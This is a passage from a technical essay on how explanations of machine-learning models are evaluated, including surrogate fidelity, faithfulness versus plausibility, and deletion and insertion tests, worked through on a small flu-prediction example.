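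Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness by checking features instead of outputs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words to classify any one review, so they knew which words each prediction relied on. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A rival method that removed features one at a time did much worse on the trees, because changing a single feature often didn't change the prediction, as in the example of the two fevers.

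That experiment works only with a model that people can already interpret. For a black box, one can explain both the model and the surrogate with the same method and compare the two lists of important features. The online catalogue of evaluation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites Messalas and colleagues (2019) for an early version of this test. They measured how many top features the two explanations shared.

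*Beyond Prediction Similarity* (Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral, 2023) developed this idea into a metric called ShapGAP, which measures the distance between the SHAP explanations of the model and the surrogate for the same input. In a talk, *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI*, Mariotti (2023) gave two versions, one using straight-line distance and one using cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the scores.

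ShapGAP does separate surrogates that fidelity can't. For the input (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value, the Shapley values are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Straight-line distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| g₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| g₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 + 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

All three surrogates match the clinic's records perfectly, but only the last one divides credit among the features as the model's Shapley values do. Mariotti and colleagues compared ShapGAP with ordinary fidelity on health and finance data. They concluded that it can be dangerous to rely on surrogates that do well at the task but have unfaithful explanations.

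ShapGAP assumes that Shapley values are the right explanation of the model. Under B's rule of removing one feature at a time, the model's list would be (0, 0, 0.2), and the last surrogate would be 0.42 away from it instead of 0. So ShapGAP can rank surrogates for someone who already accepts Shapley values, but it can't test the Shapley values themselves.

It also requires an explanation of the original model, and anyone who has one has less need for the surrogate's explanation. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes this problem for slow computer simulations. SHAP needs thousands of simulator runs for each input, and people build surrogates because that many runs would take too long. The paper also notes that quite different types of surrogate can be equally accurate, so accuracy can't show whether an explanation reflects the simulator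 or a quirk of the surrogate.

The largest comparison of outputs and reasons involves language models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an open model, whose internals researchers can examine, can stand in for a closed one. The open model is a surrogate only in a loose sense, since nobody trained it to imitate the closed one. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each pair, the researchers computed the squared correlation between the two models' answer scores. They then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and computed the squared correlation between the resulting changes in score.

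The median was 0.718 for the scores and 0.451 for the changes. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the medians were 0.719 and 0.168. Across all their data sets, agreement on outputs was higher than agreement on importance in 360 of 385 comparisons.

This gap supports the premise less strongly than it seems to, because part of it comes from pooling the "yes" and "no" questions. Good models tend to give high scores when the answer is yes and low scores when it is no, and this alone makes their scores correlate. Among questions whose true answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for outputs and 0.428 for importance. Among the "no" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models got right, the order reversed, with medians of about 0.2 for outputs and above 0.5 for importance. But restricting the questions also narrows the range of the scores, which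 tends to lower their correlation, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. I think the results show that agreement on outputs can exaggerate how alike two models are, but not that models always agree less on reasons than on answers.

Agreement on importance also varied widely between questions. The open model Qwen 2.5-14B was the best surrogate for GPT-4o. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the remaining questions, it did so 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not raise its success rate, so a surrogate's confidence in its answer does not indicate that its explanation also applies to the target model.

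### Which neighbours, and with what weights

Narrowing LIME's kernel on the flu model moved the surrogate's coefficients from explanation A towards explanation B. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows more generally that a weighted least-squares fit like LIME's, without the complexity penalty, produces several familiar kinds of importance score, depending on the weights. If someone picks the weights that produce Shapley values and then measures fidelity with the same weights, the Shapley values will naturally score well.

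Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as a fixed bound. The bound is the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over all possible inputs.

This minimum is easy to find for the flu model. Any linear function g satisfies

g(0, 0, 0) + g(1, 1, 0) = g(1, 0, 0) + g(0, 1, 0)

The model's scores for these inputs add up to 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 on the left and 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 on the right. The errors on the four inputs must account for the 0.6 difference between the two sums, so at least one error is 0.15 or more. No linear function can do better by this standard than the global surrogate, which was off by 0.15 everywhere.

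Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, examined the problem in practice with LEAF, a software package for testing LIME and SHAP. LEAF measures local fidelity on artificial neighbours that it generates the same way LIME does. Amparore and colleagues point out that this favours LIME, which chooses its surrogate to fit such neighbours.

In one of their examples, a random forest uses 10 features, mostly personality traits, to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. Each explanation keeps only its four most important features. For one person, whose model score was 0.72, LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP only 0.375. Other measures gave a different picture:

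- Local concordance is 1 minus the gap between the surrogate and the model on the input itself, with a floor of zero. SHAP scored 0.949 and LIME 0.78.
- Reiteration similarity is the overlap between the features chosen in repeated runs. SHAP chose the same four features in all 50 runs, while LIME's choice varied.
- Prescriptivity measures whether the explanation works as a recipe for changing the decision. LEAF finds the nearest input at which the surrogate gives 0.5, then checks how close the model's score is to 0.5 there. SHAP did better on this too.

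The explanation with half the local fidelity was better on every other measure. Part of SHAP's low fidelity score may come from the way LEAF turns SHAP scores into a surrogate. LEAF divides each score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. When that difference is small, the slope can be very steep, which would give poor predictions for neighbouring points. Turning importance scores into predictions always requires a convention like this, and the convention affects the fidelity score.

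SHAP's perfect stability didn't hold with more features either. With 10 features, the software can go through every subset, but with many more it has to sample them. On data sets with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP was in general no more stable than LIME. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) traces this instability to the random choice of neighbours and removes it without lowering fidelity.

Which method has higher fidelity also depends on the type of model being explained. *LEAFAGE* (2018) compared LIME with its own method, which also fits local linear models. LIME had significantly higher local fidelity in 11 of 18 settings with linear models, while LEAFAGE was better in 5 of 18 with non-linear ones. The paper attributes LIME's advantage to the many samples it draws from the whole input space, which help when the model is linear everywhere.

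Local fidelity is still meaningful, but a fidelity figure is incomplete without a description of the neighbours and their weights. Replacing fidelity with another test that alters inputs wouldn't remove the problem, because that test would also have to choose the alterations. It would help to compare explanations on several kinds of neighbourhood, so that no method is judged only on the kind that favours it. It would also help to test a surrogate on neighbours that weren't used to fit it. Han and colleagues knew of no version of LIME that did this, which means that a surrogate could overfit a small sample and still appear faithful.

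A harder problem is that artificial neighbours may not resemble any real data. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that a model can behave unreliably on such inputs. When it does, imitating that behaviour raises a surrogate's fidelity score, even though no real case would produce it.

### A complaint about the data

Eshbaugh instead criticises fidelity because a surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh defines the linearity score, λ(f), as the R² of the best linear surrogate's fit to the network f. This score was high in the insurance experiment, but the surrogate predicted the actual costs less well than an ordinary linear regression.

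That result looks odd because the ordinary regression is also linear. If both models were fitted by least squares to the same cases, their coefficients could differ only if the network's errors were correlated with the inputs. The regression is fitted to the true costs, but the surrogate is fitted to the network's predictions, so its coefficients also reflect those errors. By Zhou's distinction, this is not a fault in a surrogate meant for understanding the network.

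In the housing experiment, fidelity was a poor guide to accuracy. The highest and lowest incomes were both outside the range of the training data. For the highest incomes, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network, although λ(f) had barely changed. For the lowest, λ(f) fell to 0.289, but the network still predicted prices better, with a typical error of 0.548 compared with the surrogate's 0.676.

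These results are a good reason not to treat a surrogate's coefficients as facts about insurance or housing. But they give no reason to think that the coefficients misdescribe the network, since even a perfectly faithful explanation of a mistaken model would be misleading about the world. They don't belong in the argument for replacing fidelity with faithfulness metrics, because the four premises are about whether fidelity can show that an explanation is true of the model.

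### Where fidelity is still the right measure

Researchers still use fidelity, and the latest works listed for it in DFKI's catalogue are from 2024. It remains the right measure when the surrogate will be used in place of the original model. Mariotti and colleagues mention settings where this is necessary because the original is unavailable for security or practical reasons and a readable model is needed. The people affected then need to know how many decisions will change, which fidelity measures. It should be reported separately for subgroups as well, since an average can hide large gaps between them.

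The objection about different reasons is also much weaker here. Once a small decision tree makes the decisions, the tests in the tree are the real reasons for them, whatever the original network relied on. An auditor can read those tests directly, but to draw conclusions about the original network, the auditor needs high fidelity and a check that the two models' reasons match, such as ShapGAP.

The choice of test cases would still matter if the clinic replaced its model with g₁, because the perfect record on past patients covers only people whose two signs of fever agreed. Someone who reported no fever or headache but had a fever when the nurse checked would get a flu score of 0.1 instead of 0.7.

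## What faithfulness requires of an explanation

Fidelity compares a surrogate model with the original, whereas faithfulness compares an explanation with a model and so also applies to explanations that make no predictions, such as saliency maps. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) instead defines faithfulness by the model's behaviour.

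A model's behaviour is the outputs it gives for different inputs, which anyone who can run the model can observe. Its reasoning is how it computes those outputs. The flu model could combine the two signs of fever by computing max(x1, x2) or x1 + x2 − x1·x2. These formulas always agree for yes-or-no features, so comparing outputs can't show which one the model uses. Nearly all faithfulness metrics compare outputs, so they test whether an explanation is true of the model's behaviour rather than its reasoning.

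### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful because it shows what the classifier relied on, but it is implausible because snow is a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf.

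Explanations can also be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns from human-written explanations and then writes its own for a model's decisions. Its explanations may sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the model did. They think the worst case may be a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a model's real reasoning in predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

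They conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on people's ratings of explanations. Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires understanding the model, and anyone who understands the model doesn't need the explanation. They also reject tests of whether explanations help people make better decisions. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the explanation looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

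In the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, and 10 of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. These changes show that the explanations were useful. The evidence that they were faithful is that the researchers had deliberately chosen training images in which snow appeared behind the wolves but not the huskies.

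Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model is right. If the flu model gives a score of 0.9 to a patient who only has a cold, a faithful explanation describes how the model made that mistake. High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The surrogate g₁ matched the model on all of the clinic's records without using the measured fever.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and anyone who looks hard enough will find inputs where the explanation and the model disagree. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use.

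### How to tell which "fidelity" is meant

Many researchers don't distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas used to evaluate explanations and found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They treat fidelity and faithfulness as one property. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" interchangeably. *F-Fidelity* (2024) is a framework for evaluating faithfulness. Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths*, say that fidelity is also called faithfulness and mainly concerns surrogates, but they then give a formula for infidelity, which doesn't require a separate surrogate.

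Some work on saliency maps uses "fidelity" for what deletion-type tests measure. In work on graph neural networks, which take inputs such as molecules, it usually means how much the prediction changes when the parts the explanation picked out are removed. A fidelity of 0.3 would therefore be poor for a surrogate of a two-class model, since guessing would do better, but may be respectable if it means a fall of 0.3 in a probability.

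The formula usually shows which meaning applies. If it compares the outputs of two models on the same inputs, it measures surrogate fidelity. If it compares one model's outputs on an original input and an altered one, it measures faithfulness, whatever the metric is called. Infidelity is a borderline case because it uses the importance scores to predict how the model's output will change. Subhash and colleagues therefore list it with the tests for surrogates, while Shanklin and colleagues list it with the tests for importance scores.

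Removing important features should change the prediction a lot, and removing unimportant ones should change it very little. Papers may report either change as "fidelity", so whether a high score is good depends on which features were removed.

### The first removal tests

Mollas and colleagues say that the origins of the first faithfulness metric are unclear. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is one of the early examples they cite. Its test deletes the sentence with the highest importance score from a text and measures how much the probability of the class being explained falls. The faithfulness score is the average fall over all the texts, and calculating it does not require the correct labels. Du and colleagues credit the approach to earlier work by Nguyen.

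They ran the test on 142 short film reviews, each with two parts joined by "but", using three types of recurrent network. Their method, REAT, produced average falls of 0.311, 0.318 and 0.196, compared with 0.209, 0.188 and 0.092 for LIME. But because each review has only two parts, the test measures little more than how often a method picks the more influential one. REAT could also score a whole phrase directly, while the researchers had to add up LIME's scores for single words.

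They did not use the test on single words, because deleting even an irrelevant word could cause a big drop by making the sentence ungrammatical.

The same paper has a second test, which the researchers call interpretability. It checks whether positive words such as "refreshing" score higher than negative words such as "ridiculous" when the output being explained is positive sentiment. This measures plausibility, since it relies on human lists of positive and negative words. For one of the networks, a simplified version of REAT did best on this test, passing on 92.3% of 78 reviews, but came third out of six methods on sentence deletion.

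Deleting only the top sentence doesn't test the other scores. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested every feature's score. True importances are rarely available, so they followed a common approach and used the effect of removing a feature as a stand-in. They recorded how much the probability fell when they removed each feature, then computed the correlation between these falls and the scores.

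The flu model shows how much this stand-in matters. Explanation B, (0, 0, 0.2), lists exactly how much the model's score falls when each feature is removed alone, so its correlation is 1. Explanation A, the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), has a correlation of −1, the lowest possible. B also does better if we remove only the top feature, because removing x3 lowers the model's score by 0.2, while removing either of A's joint top features changes nothing.

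B was almost certain to do better on the test, because its scores came from the same removals that the test uses. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. They don't necessarily endorse this assumption, and it is false for the two signs of fever.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed their own network as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. This let them remove a feature by setting its weight to zero, without choosing a replacement value, and they argue that this makes the test more reliable. It also makes the test easier to pass, because zeroing a weight lowers the sum by exactly that weight times the feature's value, and both numbers are already part of the explanation.

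### Checking against features that are known

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that they could read which words each model used, so they could compare LIME's explanations with those words directly. LIME's recall, the share of those words that appeared in its explanation, was above 90%. Each explanation could list up to 10 words.

This is good evidence about LIME on small, readable models, but the test is lenient because recall doesn't penalise wrong words. If the model used four words in a review, LIME could list all four along with six that the model ignored and still score 100%.

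The bigger problem is that the check doesn't carry over to opaque models. A large neural network may use every word in a review to some extent, so a list of the words it used would be the whole review. LIME's success on simple models also doesn't show that it would succeed on complicated ones, since a linear surrogate suits a logistic regression much better than a very non-linear model.

Pfeifer and colleagues tried a similar check on random forests, which combine many decision trees. They used the forest's built-in importance scores as the ground truth, though they acknowledged that those scores are biased. Without a readable model, the ground truth has to come from another importance method, which would also need testing.

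On the flu model, the known-features check ranks A above B, the opposite of the removal tests. The model uses all three features, and A gives all three a positive score, so A's recall is 100%. B gives only the headache a positive score, so its recall is 33%.

### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin and colleagues have a scheme for describing how such tests differ. It covers metrics that keep the model fixed and look at how it responds to altered inputs. Whoever designs one has to choose:

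1. which altered inputs to compare with the original
2. what counts as a favourable response from the model
3. how to combine the results into one number.

The correlation test removes one feature at a time from the input and measures how much the model's score falls. The explanation does well if the falls correlate with the importance it assigns to each feature. Another version of the test deletes only the sentence ranked most important, and a large fall counts in the explanation's favour. This version gives one result per text, so results are combined only by averaging over texts.

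Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form, without changing how each metric ranks explanations, and sorted them into three families. The table also includes the deletion test, which isn't one of their eight but works like AOPC.

| Family | What should happen | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the model score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
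| Dependence | Disturbing the important features moves the model score | Deletion test, AOPC (average fall as one removes the top features), comprehensiveness, PGI (change after perturbing the top features) |
| Retained support | The important features alone keep the model score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Insertion test, sufficiency, PGU (change after perturbing the other features) |

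Other metrics also fit this scheme. DFKI's catalogue groups infidelity and the correlation test with sensitivity-n, which compares the summed scores of a fixed number of features with the effect of removing them together. Mollas and colleagues' truthfulness metric checks only whether each score has the right sign, so it is a weak form of correspondence. ROAR falls outside the scheme because it retrains the model after removing features instead of keeping it fixed.

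Subhash and colleagues classify metrics by the errors they detect. They describe comprehensiveness as a check for false positives, meaning unimportant features that the explanation marks as important. This works only if every explanation must include the same number of features, so that a useless feature takes the place of a useful one. Otherwise, adding a feature with no effect wouldn't change the comprehensiveness score.

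### Why the same explanation can pass one test and fail another

Suppose an explanation of the flu prediction is the rationale {x1}, a set of important features without importance scores. If we remove x1, the model's score stays at 0.9, so the prediction doesn't depend on it. If we keep only x1, the score is 0.7, which still counts as flu at a threshold of 0.5. The rationale is therefore correct if we take it to mean that x1 is enough to produce the prediction, but not if we take it to mean that the prediction depends on x1.

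Shanklin and colleagues argue that this ambiguity explains why there are so many metrics. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. But people can read a rationale in either of these ways, and they can read a list of scores as a set of predicted changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking the top few features. The explanation's purpose, such as telling someone why a bank refused them a loan, has to settle which reading is right, because the requirement of faithfulness doesn't.

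Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They look at text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

The selected words can still mislead. One of the paper's invented examples is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector could decide that the review is negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed". It could also encode its decision in the positions of the words it picks. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions carried information about the decision in three published systems. On news articles with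 four possible topics, a classifier that saw only the positions predicted the system's decision 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but the design doesn't prevent them from doing so.

Their remedy, which they call aligned faithfulness, is to require explanations to be accurate in the sense readers will understand them. For example, a model could first make its prediction from the full text and then select words that lead it to the same prediction on their own. Readers could then safely take those words as supporting evidence. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that relying on readers' expectations can promote plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. That is a real risk if designers make explanations match the reasons people expect, but less of a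 problem if expectations determine only what an explanation means and the model's behaviour determines whether it is true.

The two results for the rationale {x1} are both exact, so better measurement wouldn't make them agree. This counts against the view that one metric is correct, or at least closer to the truth, and the others measure the same thing poorly. On that view, researchers should work out which metric is most accurate instead of asking what each explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the metrics define different quantities. Their argument is weaker and isn't enough by itself, because different quantities can indicate the same thing, as the height of mercury and the resistance of a wire both indicate temperature.

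Someone could also argue that the metrics reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, only one of which is right. Shanklin and colleagues answer that all eight metrics share a standard, since each evaluates an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their scheme includes only metrics of that kind, so the agreement is partly a result of that restriction. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject the shared standard, and results from the eight metrics could not refute that view.

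## Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests change an input one feature at a time, starting with the feature the explanation ranks as most important. A deletion test removes features from the full input, while an insertion test starts from an emptied input and restores them. Both record the model's score after each step. If the model relies most on the top-ranked features, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

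### Pixel flipping and AOPC

An early version of these tests, pixel flipping, used handwritten digits. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP passes a network's output backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer until every pixel has a share. This share is the pixel's score, and it is negative if the pixel counts against the class. To test the scores, Bach and colleagues flipped pixels between their two possible values, in order of score, and tracked how the prediction changed.

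One experiment used images of a 3 and computed the pixel scores for the class 8. Pixels with negative scores should make the image less like an 8, so flipping them should make it more like one. The prediction of 3 fell sharply, and partway through the flipping the classifier identified the image as an 8. The procedure worked less well for turning a 4 into a 9. It produced a noisy blob on top of a line, and the prediction of 9 rose only moderately.

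Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, starting with the most important. Their summary score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed over k = 0 to L

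Here f is the model score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original photograph, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k replacements. AOPC is the average fall in the model score over the whole run, and higher is better. Samek and colleagues averaged it over 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They stopped after replacing 100 squares, or 15.7% of the photograph, because they weren't interested in how a map ranks the unimportant regions.

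LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one of them, a set of scene photographs. Samek and colleagues point out that gradients show which small changes would make a picture more or less like a car, rather than what makes it a car now. A low AOPC therefore doesn't show that a gradient map is wrong about small changes. All five researchers who ran this comparison had helped to develop LRP.

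### RISE's two algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the versions that most researchers now use, in the same paper as their explanation method, RISE. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the model score.
2. Set the next N most important pixels to zero.
3. Run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
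5. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve. Lower is better.

The insertion test goes the other way:

1. Run the model on a blurred copy of the image and record the score.
2. Copy the next N most important pixels from the original into the blurred image.
3. Run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original image is complete.
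5. Calculate the area under the curve of scores against the fraction of pixels restored. Higher is better.

If a run has K equal steps and the recorded scores are h₀, h₁, …, h_K, the trapezoid rule gives

area = (1/K) · Σ (hₖ₋₁ + hₖ)/2, summed over k = 1 to K

The deletion area is roughly the average model score during the run, and AOPC is the average fall from the starting score, so the two contain almost the same information, apart from where the run stops. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, use "deletion" and "insertion" for wider families of tests, and count Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation test among the deletion methods.

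Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to leave people out of the evaluation. Scoring explanations against boxes drawn by people can penalize a correct explanation, as in their example of the car on the road, and the boxes are even less useful when the model is wrong. In one of the paper's photographs, ResNet50 (a standard image network) detects a cow among some sheep, and the RISE map traces this to a black sheep. An annotator would not have drawn a box for a cow, because the photograph has none. Petsiuk and colleagues argued that automatic tests would better reflect how the classifier uses the image, avoid human bias, and cost less.

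The RISE paper includes one test, the pointing game, that uses boxes drawn by people. It counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. On ResNet50 and the PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE scored 88.9%, slightly below another method, CAM, at 90.6%. The paper warns that a good result may have little to do with what caused the prediction.

On their own two tests, RISE came first. These were the results for ResNet50 on the ImageNet validation photographs in 2018:

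| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE used 8,000 masked copies of each image in this comparison, while LIME used 1,000 samples. RISE also builds its maps by dimming parts of the image to zero, which is similar to what the deletion test does.

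### Two orders on the flu model

The flu model has so few features that we can run both tests in full. Each step covers a third of the input. If we delete x1, x2 and x3 in that order, the model's score starts at 0.9 and then goes to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The three trapezoids under this curve have average heights of (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9, (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The heights add up to 1.7 and each trapezoid is 1/3 wide, so the area under the curve is 1.7/3 ≈ 0.567.

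Since the two signs of fever are interchangeable, there are only three different kinds of order:

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.633 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.700 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.567 |

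The order x1, x2, x3 has the best deletion area, and x1, x3, x2 has the best insertion area. After x1 is removed, the model still has x2, the other sign of fever, so removing x2 next lowers the score fastest. After x1 is restored, x2 adds nothing, so restoring x3, the headache, next raises the score fastest. A good deletion order therefore removes every substitute early, while a good insertion order restores substitutes last.

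Explanation A, the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), gives the first order, and explanation B, (0, 0, 0.2), gives the third. A therefore beats B on both tests, although B did better on the single-removal tests in the previous section. The average area over all six possible orders is 0.633 for both tests, so A does no better than a random order on insertion, and B does no better on deletion.

The middle order comes from the surrogate g₁, which gave reported fever a coefficient of 0.6, headache 0.2 and measured fever 0. This order gives the highest possible insertion area but the worst possible deletion area. Someone who ran only the insertion test would conclude that the best explanation is one that ignores measured fever.

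### Different maps with identical scores

Both tests use the importance scores only to decide the order in which features are deleted or inserted. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) illustrate this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* with a saliency map for a photograph of a bird. They stretched the map's values by different amounts without changing the order of the pixels. One version was a broad glow and another was concentrated on a small region, but all four versions had identical deletion and insertion scores. On the flu model, replacing A with (90, 90, 1) would not change either area.

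Gomez and colleagues proposed three additional measures. The first is sparsity, which shows how concentrated a map is. After rescaling the map so that its values run from 0 to 1,

sparsity = 1 / (average value of the map)

Calculating sparsity doesn't involve the model. A rescales to (1, 1, 0), with a sparsity of 1.5, and B rescales to (0, 0, 1), with a sparsity of 3. B is more focused, but that isn't evidence that it describes the model better. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend sparsity only as a supplement to measures that use the model's outputs.

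The other two are correlations. Deletion correlation compares each feature's importance score with the fall in the model score at the step that removes it, and insertion correlation does the same with the rises. A map scores well if a feature with twice the importance changes the model score by twice as much. These are the results for the flu model:

| Importance scores | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
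|---|---|---|
| A: (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B: (0, 0, 0.2) | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| g₁: (0.6, 0, 0.2) | −0.93 | 1.00 |

The correlations use the sizes of the scores, but they disagree with each other, as the two tests do. For g₁, the disagreement is almost as large as possible. Both correlations also rank A above B, the reverse of the earlier correlation test.

Gomez and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to a ResNet50 that identifies bird species. RISE came fourth on deletion and fifth on insertion, but it had the highest deletion correlation, at 0.57, compared with 0.31 to 0.36 for the others. The insertion correlations were all slightly negative, between −0.04 and −0.12, so the size of a region's score in these maps was almost unrelated to how much the model's score rose when that region was restored. Gomez and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because nobody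 designed the methods to achieve this correlation. They say only a user study could show whether it matters.

### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) suggests that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Its method, HSIC, hides random patches of an image and measures how strongly the model's score depends on whether each patch is visible. HSIC's maps are sharper than RISE's. On ResNet50, HSIC had the better deletion score (0.105, against 0.114 for RISE), and RISE had the better insertion score (0.554, against 0.481 for HSIC).

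They explain that a sharp map makes the deletion test remove the most important region first, so the score drops at once. Insertion starts with almost nothing, and a spread-out map adds secondary evidence from elsewhere in the picture. This is consistent with the finding that stretching a map's values changes nothing, because stretching keeps the pixels in the same order, whereas the maps from HSIC and RISE order them differently. The results depend on whether the next pixels come from the same part of the picture or a new one. The flu model shows the same pattern, since the best insertion order adds the headache before returning to the second fever.

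Novello and colleagues conclude that RISE is far behind on deletion, while HSIC stays competitive on both deletion and insertion. Their ResNet50 figures don't support this, because RISE trails HSIC by only 0.009 on deletion and leads it by 0.073 on insertion. Their results for two newer networks fit the conclusion somewhat better, with RISE about 0.02 behind HSIC on deletion.

A score also means little outside its own experiment. RISE's insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.727 in the RISE paper and 0.554 here. The two papers used different copies of the network and different samples of ImageNet.

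### The weight of the first steps

Early changes in the model score affect the area much more than late ones, because a rise at the first step lifts every later point on the curve. In a run of K steps, a change at step k is multiplied by (K − k + ½)/K. With three features, the weights are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. For the order x1, x2, x3, the insertion area is

0.1 + 0.6 × 5/6 + 0 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.633

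With 100 steps, the first change has a weight of 0.995 and the last has a weight of 0.005.

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) chose deletion as their main test partly because the first pixels contribute disproportionately to the insertion score. But deletion weights its steps in exactly the same way, so this alone doesn't favor either test. Their better reason is that the heavily weighted steps of an insertion run use nearly empty images, while those of a deletion run use images close to the one being explained.

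They also included a random order, which makes the scores easier to judge. If the model score started at 1 and fell in a straight line, the deletion area would be 0.5. On ResNet50V2, a random order scored 0.235, and the best methods scored about 0.12. Most of the best methods' drop from 0.5 therefore also occurs with a random order.

Occlusion scored 0.350 on the same network, worse than random, and it also did worse than random on the other three. One reason may be that it removes one region at a time and misses evidence that another region duplicates, as B does with the two fevers. But that would only explain a score close to random, not a worse one. Another reason may be that a random order scatters grey across the whole photograph from the first step, which may disrupt a network more than removing the same number of pixels in blocks.

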